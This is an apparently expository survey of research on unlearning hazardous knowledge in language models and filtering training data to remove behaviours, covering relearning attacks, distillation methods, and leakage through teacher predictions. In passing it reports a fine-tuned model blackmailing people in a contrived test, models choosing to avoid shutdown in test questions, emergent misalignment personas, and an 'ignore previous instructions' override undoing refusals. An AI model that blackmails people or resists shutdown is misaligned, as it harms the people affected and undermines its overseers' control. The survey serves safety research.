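According to the paper's summary, deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5 lowers its biology score by 48.4 points and changes its MMLU score by less than 3. Both figures compare the finished model with and without those experts. The RMU step had already altered the rest of the model, and putting the new experts back seems to bypass much of its effect. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the public version drops 5.2 points on MMLU, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Intern-S2 drops 4.0 points and Gemma 4 drops 5.6.

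Most of this loss is in related fields. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57% to 75% of the decline. On those subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after the full procedure and 85.8% after RMU alone. This would be a considerable drawback for a developer who wanted the model to keep its knowledge of ordinary medicine.

Removing cybersecurity knowledge did less damage. Accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions fell from 50.8–58.9% to 26.3–29.4%, and MMLU fell by no more than 2.4 points. The main exception was Gemma 4, whose score on school mathematics problems dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%.

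### What came back after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues then put the new experts back, fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and deleted the experts again. The router is meant to send anything related to the hazardous subject to the new experts, so that deleting them also removes what the model learned from it. For comparison, they fine-tuned a version without the new experts and one that had only received RMU. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions after fine-tuning.

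| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

In the middle row, Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after deletion, 32.4% after RMU, and 63.0% after fine-tuning. Intern-S2 went from 64.3% to 29.6% and back to 64.6%. In both models, fine-tuning almost exactly reversed the effect of RMU but did not restore what the deletion had removed. This is good evidence that RMU had hidden the remaining knowledge and that the deletion's effect was more durable. Gemma 4 recovered less, and the reason is unclear.

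The best results, in the first row, depend on the developer doing the fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the public model does not have the deleted experts, so their situation is closer to the middle row. The test is also mild because the instructions excluded life-science material. It measures how much knowledge returns by accident. Measuring how much an attacker could recover would require a relearning test on biology papers. The researchers used a single random seed for each stage of training.

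REX keeps a useful version for trusted users. With the new experts in place, the fine-tuned models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on the hazardous questions than the original models did after the same fine-tuning. For an organisation that already has a trained model and wants both versions, REX is much cheaper than the new pre-training run that Selective Gradient Masking requires.

### Masking updates by their sign

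A mask can also choose which unlearning updates to allow, without setting aside any weights for deletion. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, built a method on this idea. At each step, they compute two gradients for every weight: $g_u$, from a loss that falls as the model gets worse at forget text, and $g_r$, from the ordinary loss on retain text. They apply the unlearning update only where the two have the same sign. For weight $i$, the gradient that remains is

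$$\tilde{g}_i = g_{u,i}\,\mathbf{1}[\,g_{u,i}\,g_{r,i} > 0\,],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the product of the two gradients is positive and 0 if it is not.

For a small step of size $\eta$, an unmasked unlearning update changes the retain loss by about

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta \sum_i g_{u,i}\, g_{r,i}.$$

Suppose three weights have unlearning gradients of 3, −2 and 1, and retain gradients of 1, 1 and −2. The products of each weight's two gradients sum to $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$, so the update raises the retain loss by $\eta$. Only the first weight's gradients have the same sign, and updating that weight alone lowers the retain loss by $3\eta$. In practice, the signs agree for about half the weights. The method uses a running average of past retain gradients because a single batch is a poor measure of general performance.

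Most unlearning methods allow damage to other knowledge and then try to repair it by training on retain data. When Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, made a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, it also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The model may have lost part of its representation of the word "capital" instead of the fact about France, and training on other facts about capitals could then restore what was lost.

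The second part of MUDMAN addresses a problem seen in the toy network with 1,000 facts behind one gate, where unlearning could not reach the facts once the gate had closed. MUDMAN regularly copies the model and trains the copy, called the adversary, on the forget data. It then computes the unlearning gradient on the adversary and applies it to the main model. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that this helps because the training reopens the gate in the adversary, so the gradient computed there can reach the facts stored in the main model. They did not test this mechanism directly.

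The third part rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant size because the gradient otherwise shrinks during training. In a test on a 14-million-parameter model trained to unlearn Python, the loss on Python after relearning was 8.51 with rescaling and 4.80 without.

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on models of up to about a billion parameters and report that it outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also trains against an adversary, by 40%. The sign rule accounted for most of the gain. They left out TAR's first stage, which adds noise to the model's activations, so the result may not hold against the full method. MUDMAN also did better than TAR on the biology questions in WMDP. Models given the same relearning but no unlearning scored 43.5% on those questions. Guessing would score 25%, so any method could remove only 18.5 points.

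### A dispute over the relearning tests

Each of these experiments gave the model a fixed amount of relearning. The test of rescaling, for example, used 600 passes of unlearning followed by 300 of relearning. A method that only slows recovery could do well on such a test, and the model could still return to its original level if relearning continued. This is more of a concern because the researchers ran hundreds of trials for each method to find the settings that did best after exactly that amount of relearning, which may favour settings that delay recovery just long enough.

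In the comments on the progress report, a co-author of Deeb and Roger's study wrote that curves of recovery over time would have helped show how much of the gain came from stopping relearning too early. He also found the biology results surprisingly weak, and suspected that methods trained against one kind of attack do poorly against others. One of the developers replied that their next paper would include such curves and use independent facts, so that relearning could run until it stopped improving. He agreed that the drop in biology accuracy was "underwhelming" and blamed the small overlap between the forget data and the test questions.

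The developer also described a newer technique that lowered accuracy from 40% to 28%. He said it withstood fine-tuning on independent facts, but he did not show that result. The evidence therefore supports MUDMAN more as a way to make unlearning less damaging than as a way to remove knowledge. The original paper recommends Deeb and Roger's test to determine whether the method removes a capability or only makes it harder to recover.

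### Blocking later gradients

Another approach, described in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tries to make the released model hard to retrain. Many MLP units have a gate whose output barely changes when its input is very negative, so almost no gradient passes through the gate then. The method briefly trains a copy of the model on forget data to find which gates respond, then lowers the inputs to those gates in the original.

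The measured effect of sealing is small. In a test on invented authors, a 2-billion-parameter model exactly completed an average of 4.17% of the forbidden text with sealing and 4.96% without it over the first five passes of an attacker's fine-tuning. After ten passes the gap had shrunk to 0.38 points, and the attack had moved most of the sealed inputs back out of the very negative range. These figures come from a single training seed. Sondej and colleagues had already tried several other ways of weakening the gradients that relearning depends on, and found that all did worse than ordinary unlearning updates.

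### Random labels with and without a mask

The closest controlled test of random targets combined with masking was done on image classifiers. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort pictures into classes and then tried to make it forget one class. They gave the pictures in that class random wrong labels and continued training, with correct labels on all the other pictures.

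They ran this in three ways, with the same starting model, loss and amount of computation. The first updated only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the class to be forgotten, which is the rule in SalUn, a popular unlearning method. The second updated a random half, and the third updated all the weights.

All three models' accuracy on the class fell to 0%. The researchers then tested whether the activations still distinguished the class. They averaged the activations for five of its pictures and checked whether those for other pictures of the class were closer to that average than to the other classes' averages. The table shows the results for the version with ten classes.

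| Model | Pictures of the forgotten class recovered |
|---|---|
| Chosen mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% |

The choice of mask made no measurable difference, and all three models kept far more than the retrained one. On a harder set with 100 classes, this test showed no clear difference between any of the models, including the retrained one, but linear probes again gave nearly equal results for all three kinds of training.

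One reason is that the chosen mask was hardly specific to the class. Masks for different classes overlapped only slightly more than random ones would, and a mask computed from the retained pictures overlapped just as much. The gradients were also concentrated in the later layers, which held about 92% of their squared size before any masking. Habbati and colleagues first thought this explained why the masks behaved alike, so they tested a mask that froze the last block of layers and the output layer. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and a linear probe still identified 96.8% of its pictures, compared with 98.0% under the SalUn mask and 91.8% in the retrained model. Training could hide the class without erasing it, whichever layers the mask let it change.

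The general lesson probably applies to language models, because random targets act only on their outputs too, and Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern without a mask when they used probes on Llama 2. Developers therefore have little reason to expect random-token replacement to erase more if it is restricted to the weights with the largest gradients.

The specific numbers may not carry over, because Habbati and colleagues did not study transformers or language models and warn that gradients may be distributed differently in them. Forgetting one of ten picture classes is also a much simpler task than forgetting virology. Their masks only limited which weights could change during unlearning, whereas Selective Gradient Masking and REX collect what is to be removed in one part of the network and then delete that part. The experiment is therefore not evidence against those two methods.

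## Does training a fresh copy on the altered model's outputs remove what remains?

Lee and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a model that had never learned Korean. When both were then trained on Korean, the one that had originally known it relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it slowly. They used this difference to design a removal method in which a developer first hides the capability with ordinary unlearning, then trains a new network to imitate the result. In small models, this sometimes worked almost as well as leaving the forget data out from the start. But the method takes about as much training as the original model did, and it can fail if the unlearned model's predictions on harmless text still contain information about the capability.

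### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the single token that comes next in the text, whereas distillation teaches the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. For the sentence "She took the bus", ordinary training teaches the model to predict "bus" after "She took the". A teacher might give "bus" a probability of 0.3, "train" 0.2 and "lead" 0.05, and the student learns to match all three. Companies already use distillation to make smaller models that cost less to run.

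Lee and colleagues reason that a student with random weights can learn only what appears in the teacher's predictions. They compare the student to a pupil who learns no algebra because the teacher pretends not to know any. In the toy network with 1,000 facts behind a closed gate, every output is zero, so a fresh student can match the outputs without storing any facts.

### Unlearn-and-Distill

The first version of the method, Unlearn-and-Distill, uses no noise or partial copying. Lee and colleagues tested it on the same small models as before. They made the teachers by suppressing either Korean or multiplication and division, using one of three methods: MaxEnt, RMU, or gradient ascent on forget text combined with ordinary training on retain text.

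MaxEnt sharply reduced the teacher models' performance on the targeted skills and largely preserved it on the others. Loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the roughly 12.45 that uniform guessing would give with the models' vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, taken from Google's Gemma 2. Loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

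The researchers then trained a new network of the same size to copy the teacher's predictions on the full pre-training mixture. The mixture included a lot of Korean text, but the training target at each position in that text was close to a uniform distribution.

The relearning test was the same as for the earlier copies, and it included enough training that even a model never trained on multiplication or division before the test reached about 50% accuracy on them. For every task and unlearning method, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the forget data. Teacher and student made nearly the same predictions before the test, so the student's higher starting loss can't explain why it relearned more slowly.

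The result depends on how well the capability was suppressed in the teacher. RMU suppressed arithmetic poorly. At its gentlest setting, the teacher still solved 23% of multiplication and division problems, and stronger settings did more damage to addition and subtraction. The student trained on the RMU teacher's outputs quickly relearned multiplication and division.

### Damaging the old model instead of starting again

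Training the student took as many steps as the original pre-training. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) tries to reduce this by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The student's initial weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random noise of the kind that normally initialises a network. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the teacher. When both parameters are 1 it is a new random network, which is Unlearn-and-Distill again.

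In most of the language and arithmetic tests, $\beta$ was 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of −0.20 becomes $0.4 \times 0.50 - 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.188$. Nearly all of this change comes from shrinking the old weight. Shrinking without any noise also worked, and $\alpha$ affected the results much more than $\beta$ did, so the noise in the method's name is probably not essential, and the method seems to depend on damage across the whole network.

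The researchers then distilled the teacher into the damaged copy until it regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retain data, or had made one pass through the pre-training text. They scored robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to a model trained on perfectly filtered data:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

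where $P$ is performance on the forget task after relearning. As an invented example, suppose relearning brings the unlearned model to 90% accuracy on multiplication and division, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 70%. Then $R$ is 0.5.

Damaging the model more made it more robust, but it then required more repair. In the language test the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably. In the arithmetic test, robustness improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, repairing the model took about 35% of the pre-training text for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

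The compute figure is based on the number of training steps and leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. By the usual estimate, the backward pass that computes gradients takes twice as much compute as the forward pass that makes predictions, so adding a forward pass through a teacher of the same size increases the compute per step by about a third. In arithmetic, where distillation and pre-training used the same batch size, distillation therefore saves less compute than the published figure indicates.

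UNDO also did better than methods that are designed to resist relearning but don't need a new training run. One, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Another, RepNoise, makes the model's activations on forget text resemble noise. Their results got worse as the relearning test grew from 40 steps to 500, while UNDO at $\alpha = 0.6$ stayed much closer to the filtered model.

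### The test on hazardous knowledge

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology or cybersecurity with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights and repaired the model on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google had used. That was too little to restore accuracy on MMLU after heavy damage.

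| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The researchers therefore used $\alpha = 0.25$, since a model that guesses on every subject is useless. They fine-tuned the resulting models in seven ways, varying the learning rate for each. Some used the WMDP papers, some used questions and answers, and some first shrank the model's weights by another 5%, which worked especially well against RepNoise. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects.

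But the loss of general ability offset much of this gain. Other methods offered a similar balance between MMLU accuracy and resistance to relearning, so the method no longer had the clear advantage it showed in the small models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, and expect a company with the original training text and more compute to do better. Their explanation is plausible because the more heavily damaged models had not finished recovering, but they could not test it.

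### Roger's objections

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the earlier study with Deeb, liked the idea but found UNDO's results underwhelming. In an online discussion with the researchers, he said that reaching 50% robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive". He had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1%, and thought that damaging particular weights might achieve it.

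The researchers agreed that targeted damage was promising and that 30% was a lot of compute. They replied that developers previously had nothing between ordinary unlearning and a complete new training run. They also expected companies to distil more efficiently than they had. To their surprise, their own full distillation had needed as much training as pre-training. They suspected that they had trained the original models too briefly or chosen the wrong temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities are spread. Roger conceded that he had overlooked one practical use of UNDO, which is that a developer could try it with 10% of the compute before committing to a full distillation run.

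His other objection was that a classifier might do the same job as an RMU teacher. As he understood it, RMU produces noise when text looks harmful and otherwise leaves the predictions almost unchanged. If so, a developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same small set of labelled text and apply it to each token in the corpus. The student would learn to predict noise, or receive no loss, on tokens the classifier flagged as harmful, and would copy the original model on the rest.

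One of the researchers answered that unlearning targets a model's behaviour, so a developer can keep adjusting the teacher until it behaves satisfactorily before distilling it. The researcher added that a filter's effect is unknown until training ends, and that dangerous abilities may arise from combinations of harmless text that no filter would catch. Roger doubted that the teacher's behaviour was a good guide to what the student would learn. A model might refuse to help with a weapon but still make informative predictions on the relevant pre-training text, and the student copies those predictions.

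The researchers also stressed that they needed very few labels. Roger answered that a classifier can learn from a small sample and label the rest automatically. Later work supports him on this point. Rathi and Radford trained a token classifier on a small labelled sample, then used it to label a whole corpus. Their filtering amounts to the no-loss version of Roger's proposal, with ordinary text as the target instead of a teacher's predictions.

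Roger also suggested using unlearning losses during pre-training, so that the model would train against harmful tokens instead of ignoring them. One of the researchers vaguely remembered that this disrupted general learning, but had no reference. Glarou and Jaggi later succeeded with occasional steps of gradient ascent, which makes the suggestion look more promising, at least for small models.

### How harmless text can carry the capability

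The researchers' best reply to the classifier proposal was that a teacher's predictions can reveal unwanted knowledge even on harmless text. They gave the example of a company with two data centres, one in a secret location. Suppose the secret one is in Lyon and the other is in Oslo. A perfect filter removes every sentence about Lyon but leaves "The company's data centre is in Oslo". A teacher trained on text about both might give each city a probability of 0.5 after "is in".

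Ordinary training on that sentence minimises $-\ln p(\text{Oslo})$ and teaches the model nothing about Lyon. Distillation minimises

$$-0.5\,\ln p(\text{Oslo}) - 0.5\,\ln p(\text{Lyon}),$$

which is lowest when the student also gives each city a probability of 0.5. The student has now learned the secret location from a text that never mentions it. Unlearning the teacher first would help, but perhaps not enough. If it lowered Lyon's probability to 0.01, Lyon could still stand out among the wrong answers, and the student would copy that too.

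The researchers had seen something similar in a preliminary test with children's stories. They left the forget text out of the distillation data, but the student still did well on it, apparently because the teacher's predictions on the other stories carried enough information about it. They gave no figures, and some of this performance would have come from general knowledge of English, since Roland and colleagues found that models can predict stories on a withheld topic fairly well. In another test, the researchers made the teacher unlearn stories about trees before distilling it, and the student was still vulnerable to relearning, which is harder to attribute to general knowledge of English.

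The same filtering worked when the capability was Korean. Korean words are hardly ever plausible in an English sentence, whereas "tree" is a plausible next word in many places where another word appears, and English stories with and without trees have much the same context. The researchers expect leakage to depend on this kind of similarity. Virology is probably closer to the tree stories, because it shares much of its vocabulary and context with ordinary biology.

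Roger was only about 60% confident that an RMU teacher would behave like a filter in practice. The researchers thought that small differences in the teacher's predictions on harmless text could matter, but neither they nor Roger had tested this. RMU's poor result in arithmetic doesn't settle the question, because RMU had not suppressed the capability well in that teacher to begin with.

### Recovering memorised answers from probabilities

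*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025) provides more direct evidence of leakage. Behrens and Zdeborová trained teachers to memorise random labels, which contain no pattern, so a student can't work out the held-out labels from the rest. In a simple example with three classes, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the data labelled about 50% of the remaining points correctly. A student trained only on the labels scored about 30%, close to chance.

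A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher with $d$ weights $w$ gives an input $x$ the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}} \quad\text{of a positive label, so that}\quad w\cdot x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each exact probability gives one linear equation for the unknown weights, whereas a plain label shows only whether $w \cdot x$ is positive or negative. With $d$ independent examples, the student can solve for every weight and reproduce all the teacher's answers, including those for inputs it wasn't trained on. In Behrens and Zdeborová's version of this experiment, $d$ was 1,600.

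How much leaks depends on the temperature $\tau$, which divides the logits before they become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at a temperature of 1, and 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26 at a temperature of 10. At 0.1, the first probability is practically 1, so the student gets little more than a label. Behrens and Zdeborová also taught a small transformer to memorise sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. At a temperature of 10, a student trained on enough of those sums answered all the rest correctly. It did no better than the teacher on sums outside the teacher's training set, so it had copied what the teacher had memorised without learning the rule. At 0.1, the student's results no longer depended on the teacher.

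These teachers had not been trained to suppress what they had memorised, and most of them were tiny. A good unlearned teacher would leak less. Still, the experiments show that a student can learn a memorised answer without seeing text that contains it, and Behrens and Zdeborová also found some leakage from a fine-tuned GPT-2.

### Does a fresh start block hidden signals?

In a later personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the distillation paper's first author, Bruce Lee, gave another reason why a fresh student might be safe. He drew on research into subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In the first experiments, this happened only when teacher and student had started from the same weights. A student with new random weights should therefore not pick up traits this way.

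Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting weights. They fine-tuned teachers on documents that presented an animal, such as the bear, as the one people love most. Students then wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The researchers discarded any text that mentioned the animal or contained words associated with it, but the students still came to prefer it. For bears, this happened in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Among models of the same size, students that shared the teacher's starting weights had no consistent advantage.

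Much of the signal was easy to explain, because the teacher ranked words related to the animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers trained students on only the teacher's top ten tokens and removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, the effect fell sharply. Some of it remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none remained when a 160-million-parameter teacher trained a 410-million-parameter student.

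A developer could try the same precaution with an unlearned teacher by dropping hazardous terms from the predictions the student copies. This might work for the specialised vocabulary of virology, but it would not stop the student from learning a fact when the answer is an ordinary word, such as the city in the data-centre example.

The students in these experiments had already gone through pre-training, unlike the randomly initialised student in Unlearn-and-Distill. Tang and colleagues also tested students from earlier in pre-training. Those from step 2,000 of a 143,000-step run acquired almost none of the preference for bears, and the ability to acquire it appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. If a fresh student develops in a similar way during distillation, it would soon become sensitive to the signal. The success with Korean is therefore better explained by how little the teacher's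 predictions revealed than by the student's different starting weights.

### Distillation that keeps the old weights

Lee suspects that robust unlearning will always take a lot of compute, because a network's weights support many abilities at once and removing one means rebuilding structure that the others use. He thinks removal requires damaging the network enough, but that such damage doesn't guarantee removal, so a developer still has to run relearning tests after distillation. He sees more promise in planning for removal from the start with methods such as Selective Gradient Masking, which *Beyond Data Filtering* found to be as resistant to relearning as strict filtering.

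Two methods from 2026 use distillation without a fresh network. One of them, *SHRED*, trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of tokens it should forget. Brief fine-tuning on the forget data then raised the model's score for knowledge of that material by 0.15, compared with 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. This rise is smaller than Lee's account would suggest for a model that keeps its old weights. But, as with MUDMAN, a brief test can't show whether the knowledge was removed or just takes longer to recover.

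*DUET* (2026) starts with a teacher whose prompt makes it refuse questions about a subject, then trains a student to refuse without the prompt. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, an instruction to ignore previous instructions largely undid the teacher's refusals but had less effect on the student's, which didn't depend on a prompt that a user could override. The attack didn't change the weights, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would quickly restore the student's answers.

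## Do the results hold for behaviours as well as knowledge?

The results for knowledge apply only partly to behaviours. In the most direct test so far, removing the fine-tuning examples that seemed to teach a behaviour usually worked no better than removing examples at random. Researchers have had more success during pre-training by adding text that shows the behaviour they want or by changing what the model learns from particular tokens.

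### Why a habit may be harder to remove

Facts about Ebola appear mostly in documents about Ebola, so a filter can select them by topic. A habit such as presenting both sides of an argument is harder to filter this way, because it can appear in an answer on any subject and thousands of examples may each encourage it slightly.

A habit can also come with a persona, a character the model has learned to imitate. Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Work by OpenAI suggests that the narrow training strengthens a misaligned persona in the model. Similarly, training a model to answer coding questions helpfully might bring out everything else it associates with a helpful assistant, including habits absent from the coding answers.

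A toy calculation shows why a filter would struggle in both cases. Let $p$ be the probability that a model shows the habit, and suppose that each of 25,000 fine-tuning examples adds a small amount $\delta_i$ to its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2 + \sum_i \delta_i.$$

Without fine-tuning, $p$ is 12%. If every fine-tuning example adds 0.0002 to the log-odds of $p$, fine-tuning raises $p$ to 95%. Removing any 10% of the examples then leaves $p$ at 92%, and removing any 25% leaves it at 85%. If the whole effect comes instead from 500 examples that add 0.01 each, a filter that removes those 500 brings $p$ back to 12%.

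### The OLMo-3 experiment

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to filter habits out of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. Its developers had pre-trained it, then mid-trained it in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, focused on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, before fine-tuning it on conversations. In the main experiment, Rosser and Lee started from the mid-trained model and changed only the fine-tuning data, so their results don't show what filtering the pre-training text would do. To save compute, they trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the official fine-tuning set.

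They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an argument
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers that favour the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Next, they scored every example for how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour, using four methods: a language model as a judge, linear probes, a comparison of how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations, and EK-FAC, which uses gradients to estimate each example's influence. For each method, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores, fine-tuned the mid-trained model again on the rest, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

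Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, except for refusal. A probe seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that training run had failed to produce a working assistant, and the model scored low on the other behaviours too. Removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

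The scoring methods might have been bad at finding the right examples. To check, Rosser and Lee ran a control in which they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
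| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe therefore work when a behaviour has a concentrated and recognisable source. But the control was much easier than the main experiment, because half the examples were bad and all the bad ones were about one subject. The methods could still miss subtler causes.

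Training on coding problems alone gave more evidence that the habits did not come from a small set of sources. The model still picked up most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold type and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase. When the researchers added back the quarter of the examples that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusal, the model began to refuse again.

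### Bold type and a conflicting replication

Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model again after removing the double asterisks that mark bold type in the training examples, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall. Bold should be the easiest habit to target, since those asterisks identify it in the text.

A commenter on their post tried a quick replication with Claude's help and got a different result. The commenter reported that removing bold from "the right data" did help, and believed that the original test had changed only the coding examples. The post describes removing the marks from the training data without mentioning such a limit. The commenter also found bold in 69% of the model's answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The two sets of questions may have differed, and the commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.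 The result for bold type is uncertain until someone repeats the test with shared code.

### Taught or already there?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why filtering failed. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through faint signals spread across all the data, or the model may already have an assistant persona with these habits, which fine-tuning only brings out.

They think the second is more likely for OLMo-3, because its mid-training had already included conversations that its developers later reused for fine-tuning. Just starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay" raised several of the behaviours to the level of the fine-tuned model. In another test, the researchers gave the mid-trained model the beginning of an answer, cut off just before a behaviour appeared. The model then showed most of the behaviours without any fine-tuning, but not refusal or the validation of feelings.

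Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught those two behaviours, yet filtering worked on only one. An existing persona can't easily explain why the model still validated feelings after filtering, so the first explanation may be right for that habit.

The researchers also repeated part of the experiment on a version of OLMo-3 that had gone through pre-training but not mid-training. This model could hardly act as an assistant at first, but after four times as much fine-tuning it showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering out two of these behaviours (presenting both sides and validating feelings) worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings at 10% removal. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced less of the full model's behaviour. Both results suggest that mid-training had made the behaviours harder to filter. But the models that showed less of a behaviour were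 often worse assistants overall, so some of the apparent removal may have been general damage.

The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. The fine-tuned model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official version of OLMo-3. This low rate could hide modest effects of filtering.

### Replacing answers instead of dropping them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that keeping the prompts and replacing the answers worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo-3's fine-tuning data. When a larger Gemini model had written the answers, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it blackmailed people in a contrived test. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the researchers used the dataset's original answers, which came from other companies'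 models.

They then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to just those prompts removed the confusion about the year, but dropping those prompts altogether had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail when they tried both changes on 540 prompts that had led to role-play.

The likely reason is that dropping a prompt leaves the model without an example of how to respond, so it generalises from milder forms of the habit elsewhere in the data, whereas a replacement answer teaches it a different response. Stripping the bold marks from an answer also replaces it, which makes the commenter's result more plausible. But replacement did not work for the tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, which depended little on which model had written the answers.

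In *phantom transfer*, a related failure, a bias passes from one model to another through training text even after a filter has removed every mention of it. In the original experiments, filters based on language models failed even when they were given the bias to look for. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that simple text embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers, can still reveal which bias a dataset carries. This fits the idea that the signal is spread thinly over many documents. Because each document may carry only a trace, deciding which ones to remove is harder than recognising the bias in the whole dataset.

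### Text about AI in pre-training

Filtering had a clearer effect on behaviour when it was applied to pre-training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models misbehave partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems misbehaving. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on ordinary data. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pre-training data. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

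The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks and tested whether the effect extended to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

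| Training data | Situations covered by the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference. Training on more text about misbehaving AI moved it to about 50%, which is poor evidence that it had learned to misbehave. The evidence is stronger for the effects of filtering and of adding good examples, because both resulting models clearly favoured the aligned action, here and on the textbook questions.

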